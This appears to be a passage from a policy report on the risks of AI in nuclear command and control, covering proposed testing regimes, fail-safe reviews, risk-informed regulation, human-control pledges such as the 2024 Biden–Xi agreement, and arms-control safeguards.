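The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulating attacks on the software and its users. These tests address the human miss rate. The memo also proposes that STRATCOM help carry out the assessments. STRATCOM knows the operations best, but it would be judging equipment it may want to use.

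The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls for fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of a country's whole nuclear system. These seem the best way to find an AI fault shared across systems, because reviewers can look at sensors, intelligence and communications together. Williams warns that such reviews can no longer assume systems behave largely as designed or that engineers can fully test them.

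Risk-informed regulation is common in nuclear power. Regulators combine fixed requirements with estimates of risk, and concentrate on the parts that contribute most to the risk. In the worked example, a regulator would spend more effort on the combined model than on the satellite software. The regulator would also need fixed rules, such as requiring a separate assessment from each sensor, because the risk estimates are so uncertain.

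Pledges of human control deal mainly with automatic launch. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, Section 1638 of the U.S. defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 similarly sets a policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the military carries out the president's nuclear decisions. A president who ordered a launch because of a false warning would comply with both the agreement and the law. Even Perimeter might satisfy a loosely worded pledge, since an official in a bunker made the final decision.

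The UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding resolution in 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command. More ambitious agreements are politically difficult. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that governments may find it easier to cooperate on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear or AI issues.

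The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements on human control must turn that principle into operational safeguards. For example, two governments could each promise never to let a single AI model supply both confirmations of an attack. Neither could easily inspect the other's software, but both would have reason to comply, because a false confirmation could lead either one to start a nuclear war that destroyed its own country.
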